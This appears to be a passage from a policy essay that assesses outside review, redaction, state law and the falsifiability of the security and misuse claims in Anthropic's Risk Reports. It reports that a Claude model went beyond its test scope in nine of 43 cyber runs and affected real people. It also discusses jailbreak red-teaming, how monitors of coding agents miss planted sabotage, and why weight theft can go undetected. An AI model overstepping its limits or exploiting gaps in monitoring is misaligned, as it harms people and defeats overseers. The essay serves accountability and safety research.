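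*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) is the clearest example of how access to internal material changes a review. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker to them than the public evidence did.

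In this case, the hidden text made Anthropic's safeguards look worse. The same may be true of the hidden text on weight security, since a caveat usually describes what a control fails to do.

Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it, but it did neither. That is to its credit, given how critical the review was. The veto power is still a problem, because readers can't know how many critical reviews a company has blocked.

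Anthropic has since given up some of this control. In October, the company announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). The METR staff also received company hardware and office space, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

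The first results came out in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's wider findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions and to describe in general terms what was missing. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes a second opinion especially useful.

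Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, had argued against this kind of outcome six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She wrote that companies' claims about losing control of AI were too imprecise for anyone to verify. She wanted evaluators to publish as much evidence as possible, so that readers would have to trust them not to lie but would not have to trust their judgement. Publishing it would also help people spot an evaluator who was too friendly to the company.

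*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too little independence, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

METR's published reviews have repeatedly told Anthropic that its arguments were inadequate, which is decent evidence against the charge that METR is too friendly. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can say that a risk is higher than Anthropic claims but can't delay a release, and Anthropic could end the arrangement.

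These reviews cover sabotage, misalignment and automated research, but not the two security claims. None covers the August report's sections on chemical and biological weapons or its appendix on weight security. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also compared companies, but it was about AI agents misbehaving inside them, not weight theft or jailbreaks.

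### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have provided much better evidence about the misuse claim. They test safeguards by attacking them, and the UK institute found new jailbreaks that Anthropic's own methods had missed. Outsiders with ordinary access can run simpler versions of these tests, as FAR.AI did when it compared four companies.

The institute has also published bad news about a company that gives it access. It tested Claude Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute published its account on 4 August. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts when it published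 its Risk Report ten days later.

This is much more independent than commenting on a company's draft, because the institute ran the test, held the records and could report what happened before the company had formed a view. But the institute left companies' names out of its 2025 comparison of safeguards. Breaking a model's safeguards also doesn't measure how hard it would be to steal the model's weights. To measure that, testers would have to attack the company's network or its cloud hosts.

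### What redaction hides

Anthropic says it removes text from its public risk assessments when the text might make misuse more likely, or when it might reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify this. Technical employees and some outside reviewers can read the redacted passages, and Anthropic asks its reviewers whether the redactions are appropriate.

The effect on the theft claim is easiest to see in the August report's list of ten weight-security controls. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Suppose a reader cares most about two of the ten, the limits on outgoing data and the need for a second person's approval. If any four controls were equally likely to be the ones without caveats, the chance that both of these are among them is

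(4/10) × (3/9) ≈ 13%.

So there is about an 87% chance that at least one of the two most important controls has a limitation that the reader can't see. The reader also can't tell how serious the limitation is. The control might not cover an old test server with no weights on it, or one of the largest computing clusters.

There is a good case for hiding which control had an exception. A thief who knew would know where to start, and Anthropic can't withdraw a document once people have copied it. AI models may also learn from published text, which is one reason Anthropic gave for withholding some weaknesses in its internal monitoring. It wanted to keep them out of search indexes and training data. It keeps the weapons scenarios behind the misuse claim secret for a similar reason, which means readers can't check them.

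But a company can usually reveal how serious a weakness is without revealing where it is. Anthropic could have an outside security firm read the six caveats and publish how many would matter to a criminal group. An attacker would learn very little from that number.

Before publishing its August report, Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft section on misalignment misrepresented or over-redacted what the company knew. According to The Next Web, the model, which took 24 minutes, objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about alignment, and suggested publishing a more abstract version. It also called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report with the incident still redacted.

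Publishing those criticisms was admirably open, but a model's review of its own developer's assessment of it cannot replace an outside review. METR's 2025 review is a better precedent. METR compared the redacted and unredacted drafts and found the redactions justified on balance, so readers did not have to rely only on the company's word that it had not hidden too much. Nobody has published a comparable judgement about the six caveats.

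### When Anthropic's policy calls for outside review

In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic wrote that third parties would ideally decide which developers must make safety arguments and whether those arguments are good enough. Its own commitments are weaker. It said it aims to have credible, independent outsiders review its Risk Reports, but it planned on a review by at least one "disinterested external party" only once its models reached the threshold for automated research.

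In version 3.0, that meant a model able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic decides when a model has reached that point, and therefore when the policy calls for an outside review. METR's doubts in November about the early-warning threshold show that well-informed people can disagree about such judgements. Under this rule, a model that greatly helped with biological weapons but did little for AI research would not trigger a review.

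Since April 2026, version 3.2 has provided a second way to start an outside review of a Risk Report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can request one. The trust must also approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. When the August report was published, the trust had not requested a review of it. METR reviewed two sections anyway, but a request from the trust could also have covered the weapons sections and weight security. Thezvi wrote that he would "at minimum" make such a request next time.

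According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the policy now also requires Anthropic to disclose redactions and lets several reviewers divide up the unredacted text. Dividing it makes sense because few people are experts in both virology and network security, but it risks leaving nobody to check how the parts fit together. That check matters because the claim that safeguards prevent misuse depends on the claim that the model weights are protected from theft.

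Critics disagree about how much these rules matter. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the policy research group GovAI, Risk Reports make Anthropic more transparent but still rely largely on self-reporting. Thezvi wrote that Anthropic itself presumably decides whether it has made a "strong argument" for safety, and he saw no reason ever to avoid outside review.

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite of the policy for Anthropic and defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He was enthusiastic about the move towards outside review, but by thezvi's account he also considered such reviews high-stakes and experimental. That was a fair reason for caution in February, but it is much less persuasive after METR's reviews, which embarrassed Anthropic a little and do not seem to have done it serious harm.

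### What California and Illinois require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer could comply while stating openly that it can't stop a foreign intelligence agency from stealing its weights.

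SB 53 lets developers redact text to protect trade secrets, security and public safety. The developer has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. It also has to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so the law doesn't require a developer to report a theft that hasn't yet harmed anyone in this way.

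California's law gives critics more leverage than a voluntary policy does. In February 2026, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity, and the group said it lacked safeguards that OpenAI's framework required against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied because the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, but it conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The dispute resembles the one over Mythos Preview, except that California can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation.

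The document a developer designates as its legal framework determines what it can be fined for. Anthropic handles SB 53 in a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin called that framework a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Dario Amodei defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Flexibility is useful when the science is changing this fast, but it also means that a court might not enforce the promises Anthropic is best known for.

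According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the state's new law is the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These audits could provide the first regular outside evidence about whether a frontier model is hard to steal if auditors read the redacted caveats and try to reach the weights. Checking only that a company followed its own framework will add little to what SOC 2 auditors already do.

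## Which security claims could be shown false

An auditor can test a security claim only if some possible result would contradict it. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), by Cormac Herley of Microsoft, argues that many claims in computer security fail this condition. Its premise is that a successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure.

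### Herley's argument and the replies to it

People protect things to keep them safe in the future, which nobody can observe. A system that nobody has broken into may be secure, or attackers may not have found its flaw yet. So nobody can disprove a critic's claim that a system is insecure unless the critic also says when the attack will come. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but a critic could still insist that someone will eventually guess it.

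The same problem affects any claim that a measure is necessary. To refute "no company is secure without hardware keys", a sceptic would have to find a company that is secure without them, and no observation can show that a company is secure. A single successful attack, however, refutes a claim that a measure is sufficient.

Security advice therefore accumulates, since a new attack is a reason to add a measure but no evidence can justify removing one. Herley calculated that someone who used a strong, different password for each of 100 accounts would have to memorise the equivalent of about 1,360 digits of pi. He concluded that nobody gets any feedback on whether such advice works, not that it is worthless.

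Claims that a measure improves security are hard to refute, as are claims that something is secure. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same voyage unless a ship sinks, and if an attack hits one user in a million each year, researchers would have to follow millions of users for years to see whether a measure made a difference. Only a handful of companies have frontier models to steal, so comparing their theft rates would show almost nothing. A reader commenting on Schneier's *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), a blog post about Herley's paper, objected that security is a spectrum and that the right question is "insecure to whom, your neighbor or the NSA?" That is a good objection to calling anything simply "secure", but Herley had already considered claims that a measure improves security.

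Measuring attackers' effort works better. According to the *Conference Report* on a 1996 computer assurance meeting, researchers at Chalmers University in Sweden had students attack a system and found that they took about four hours on average to break in. Anthropic's red-team hours are the same kind of measurement. They can contradict a claim about how long a given kind of attacker would need, but not a claim about attackers in general.

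A mathematical proof doesn't remove the problem either, because it covers only the attacks in its model. The US standards agency NIST gives an example in its *Status Report on the First Round* of the contest to choose a new encryption standard. The designers of one candidate, DFC, proved it secure against some forms of attack, but other researchers then attacked reduced versions with methods outside the proof's assumptions. The designers acknowledged that provable security is "not a panacea outside its domain of applicability".

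AI developers mainly claim that their defences are sufficient, which limits the force of Herley's argument against them. Anthropic argues that its defences are enough to stop certain attackers, so a theft by a hacktivist group would be evidence against that claim. But Herley assumed that people recognise a bad outcome when it happens, as a bank customer does when money is missing. Copying model weights leaves the original file in place, so for years only the thief might know that Anthropic's claim was false.

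The argument also gives some support to Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its lists of required controls as "overly rigid". Once a control is on such a list, no evidence can show that it is unnecessary. The drawback of dropping the lists is that an auditor can easily check whether a company has installed a control, but not whether criminals would fail to steal its weights.

### Sorting the published claims

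*Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* defines a claim as a statement that people can evaluate for truth and support with objective evidence. Anthropic's claims vary a lot in how well they meet that definition.

| Group | Claim | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Testable with a number | 5.2% of employees work in security and related roles | A different headcount |
| Testable with a number | Simple repairs to classifiers often take 1–10 days | A record in which most took longer |
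| Testable with a number | Effective public universal jailbreaks are available one day in 5–10, or less | More open days than that over several months |
| Testable only by an insider | Nobody took weights when contractors reached Claude Mythos Preview | Logs showing that a copy left the perimeter |
| Testable only by an insider | Anthropic has fixed every jailbreak it knows of except the latest | An older one that still works |
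| Not testable as worded | Theft would be "difficult for most attackers" | Nothing definite |
| Not testable as worded | Safeguards are "significant obstacles" to misuse | Nothing definite |
| Not testable as worded | Weapons risk is "very low but not negligible" | Nothing definite |

The jailbreak forecast is the best of these claims. Over the nine months to February 2026, it allowed for roughly 27 to 54 days with an effective public jailbreak, and Anthropic knew of none. The forecast could have failed and didn't, which makes it better evidence than reassurance. People could still dispute which jailbreaks count, since Anthropic wrote that it is often unclear whether a jailbreak that slightly degrades the model's answers is "highly effective".

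The repair estimate is looser, because the word "often" means no single slow repair would contradict it. Still, Anthropic admitted in February that repairs were slower than it had hoped, and promised to return to the subject in its next Risk Report. It could do this only because it had written down an expectation.

The staffing figure is the easiest to check, at least for someone with the staff records, but it is the least informative about whether an attempt to steal the weights would fail.

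Insiders may also not have tested the claims that only they can test. In February 2026, Anthropic still expected classifier outages to be rare, although by The Next Web's dates the gap on its contractors' platforms had already lasted about nine months.

Readers care most about the claim that stealing the weights is "difficult for most attackers", but it is hard to say what would refute it. If a criminal group stole the weights, Anthropic could reply, perhaps correctly, that the theft had been difficult, that most other groups would have failed, or that the thieves must have had a state's help because they succeeded.

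"Most" is also a weak word when some kinds of attacker far outnumber others. Suppose 10,000 hobbyists and 50 organised groups want the weights. A company that stopped every hobbyist and none of the groups would have stopped 99.5% of attackers. Anthropic's list of in-scope attackers rules out that reading because it includes organised criminals and corporate spies. The list is therefore much more useful to a critic than the sentence it is meant to explain.

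### Narrowing the attackers in scope

A developer can make a security claim harder to refute by excluding the attackers most likely to refute it. Anthropic's May 2025 amendment on insiders had this effect. If an engineer with access to the weights had stolen them for money, the theft would have counted against the old claim but not the new one.

Anthropic defended the amendment by arguing that few employees could steal a model and that jailbreaks were more likely than such theft to spread dangerous help. The blogger thezvi generally wants developers to honour their thresholds, but accepts that they must sometimes loosen a rule, because a company that can never relax its rules will never adopt strict ones. The amendment also made the security claim more precise by defining which insiders it covered.

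In May 2025, Anthropic's list of out-of-scope attackers applied only to the standard on theft. In an appendix to its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic extended the list to the misuse claim, without giving a reason there. If a state programme that specifically targeted Anthropic found a lasting jailbreak, this would apparently no longer count against the claim that the safeguards are robust. The change is easy to miss, but its practical effect is probably small, because the misuse claim was always mainly about people with basic technical backgrounds.

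### Deciding later what the standard meant

Anthropic's policy required safeguards to be "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse but did not say how a model could fail to meet this standard. In a footnote to the red-teaming requirement, Anthropic said that the requirement does not specify the number of hours, the testers' access or the "pass-fail criteria". Anthropic interpreted "robust" to mean "significant obstacles" in the same report in which it declared the standard met.

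Anthropic may well have chosen this threshold before it saw the results, but outsiders cannot rule out that it chose the threshold to fit the results.

The company openly defended its reading, arguing that demanding perfect safeguards would impose burdens out of proportion to the benefits. It said it had aimed to stop universal jailbreaks from being easy to find and use.

That last explanation is the strongest part of the defence because it implies a test. If people could still find a working universal jailbreak with an internet search, Anthropic would have failed to meet its goal. If the company had put that goal in the policy itself, critics would have had much less to complain about.

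Thezvi no longer takes such documents literally "in either direction". He expects developers to rewrite inconvenient thresholds, but also to act when a model is obviously dangerous without technically crossing one. If he is right, loose wording does less harm than it might. But readers then have to rely on the company's judgement, and the written standard was supposed to reduce that reliance.

### Counting every weakness found as a success

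In May 2025, Anthropic cited the jailbreaks its testers had found, and its fixes for them, as part of the evidence that its safeguards were sufficient. If the testers had found none, that would surely have been evidence for the safeguards too.

Both results can't raise confidence in the same claim. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that the safeguards are adequate. Testers would find a serious jailbreak 40% of the time if the safeguards are adequate and 90% of the time if they aren't. The reader should then update as follows:

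P(adequate | jailbreak found) = 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.27) ≈ 51%

P(adequate | nothing found) = 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.03) ≈ 93%.

If the absence of reported jailbreaks would have raised the reader's confidence to 93%, a reported jailbreak has to lower it. A good repair can raise it again, perhaps above 70%, but only if someone tests the repaired system and reports the results.

Anthropic can reasonably answer that its standard also requires it to find and fix jailbreaks promptly. If the company finds and fixes a jailbreak in three days, that is evidence against the claim that jailbreaks are hard to find, but evidence for the claim that the company fixes them quickly. A company that treated every jailbreak it found as a failure would also soon stop looking for them.

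*Guarantees in Security* (2024) offers a more general version of this answer. It proposes that security claims should develop the way the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos thought scientific theories and mathematical theorems do, by improving as people find counterexamples. This is a sensible account of how defences get better, but in Popper's version a counterexample refutes the old theory, and the new one must also be tested. A developer that follows this model should say which claim the jailbreak refuted and what it now claims instead.

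### Safety cases without the older industries' methods

Supporters of AI safety cases often justify them by pointing to their use in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that this justification holds only if AI researchers also borrow the methods that make safety cases useful in those industries.

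In those industries, engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and maintain it until they retire the system. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, so test flights without crashes are only part of the argument. AI safety cases mostly concern the decision to release a finished model, and base the claim that it is safe on tests that did not reveal dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues would also want to see, for example, whether the developer changed the training data to limit what the model learns about weapons.

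They worry that AI developers will end up with "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision. They report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt goes further, and thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues also go further, objecting that once a developer has one compelling case, "testing can stop". Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence, and that the military standards Bowen and colleagues cite come with reviews that continue until a system leaves service. They suspect that the narrow AI versions contributed to the misunderstanding.

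The main criticism has decent answers. The field is new, and Feakins and colleagues themselves credit its researchers with rigorous testing methods. They also expect many numerical methods from older industries to work badly on systems as unpredictable as language models. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports at least partly address the complaint about one-off documents.

The older industries don't always apply their own methods well either. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was little more than a paperwork exercise and had missed the dangers that caused the crash.

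Two of the York proposals, hazard logs and safety integrity levels, would make the security claims easier to test. A hazard log is a running record of each known danger and what the organisation is doing about it. Developers would find it harder to present an old weakness as a planned improvement if they kept dated logs and let outside reviewers read them. Safety integrity levels are targets for how far a system must reduce a risk, and industry standards usually define them. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels look similar, but the company defines them itself and can change them. If a standards body set the levels, a developer could not narrow or reinterpret them just before it had to meet them.

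### How to word a claim that a test could contradict

Herley's remedy is to state the conditions under which a measure should make an observable difference, so that seeing no difference would refute the claim. The monitoring criterion in Anthropic's policy already required something similar.

For jailbreaks, a developer could claim that skilled testers need at least 1,000 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak. If that were true, testers would find two or fewer on average in 2,000 hours. If the finds were also independent, they would find six or more less than 2% of the time. The developer could therefore announce in advance that six or more would mean the claim had failed.

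Theft claims need an attacker's budget as well. Herley points out that nobody can show whether a phrase like "a sufficiently motivated attacker" has been satisfied. A developer could instead claim that five professional testers with six months, $2 million and an ordinary employee's laptop will not copy out a dummy file the size of the weights. If the testers succeed, the claim is false, and the developer can't explain the result away by deciding that they were unusually sophisticated. The UK example safety case and the draft SL5 standard both give their attackers budgets, of $30,000 and $1 billion respectively, so there is no technical obstacle to specifying one.

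Because a theft might go unnoticed, developers also need to test their monitoring with planted incidents. Anthropic does this for sabotage by its own models. In February 2026, it reported that an AI supervisor watching its coding agents had caught 91% of 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks. However, it had not tested the second model, which filters the supervisor's alerts before staff see them. If that filter wrongly discarded one real alert in ten, the system would catch about 82% of attacks.

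The same method would work for theft. Security staff could copy dummy weights out of the secure environment at unannounced times and count how often the monitors detected it. If the monitors caught all 60 attempts, the company could be fairly confident that they miss fewer than 5% of similar ones. Staging 60 transfers would also cost far less than hiring professionals to attempt 60 break-ins.

Outsiders should choose some of the planted incidents, because a monitor that catches the thefts its designers imagined may still miss others. Thezvi made a related point about Anthropic's list of eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. Showing that Anthropic has dealt with all eight is good evidence about other dangers only if the eight are a "held out test set", meaning that Anthropic did not prepare for them specifically.

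Publishing repair times is the easiest of these changes. A developer could promise to fix nine in ten serious jailbreaks within ten days and all of them within sixty, then publish, after each fix, the dates the jailbreak was reported and repaired.

The main obstacle to making precise claims is probably the embarrassment when they fail. A developer that promises repairs in ten days and takes twelve has broken its promise, but a rival that promised only to act "promptly" could take just as long without breaking its own. Regulators could remove that disadvantage by requiring every large developer to state its failure conditions in the same form. The auditors who start work in Illinois in 2028 would then have specific conditions to check.
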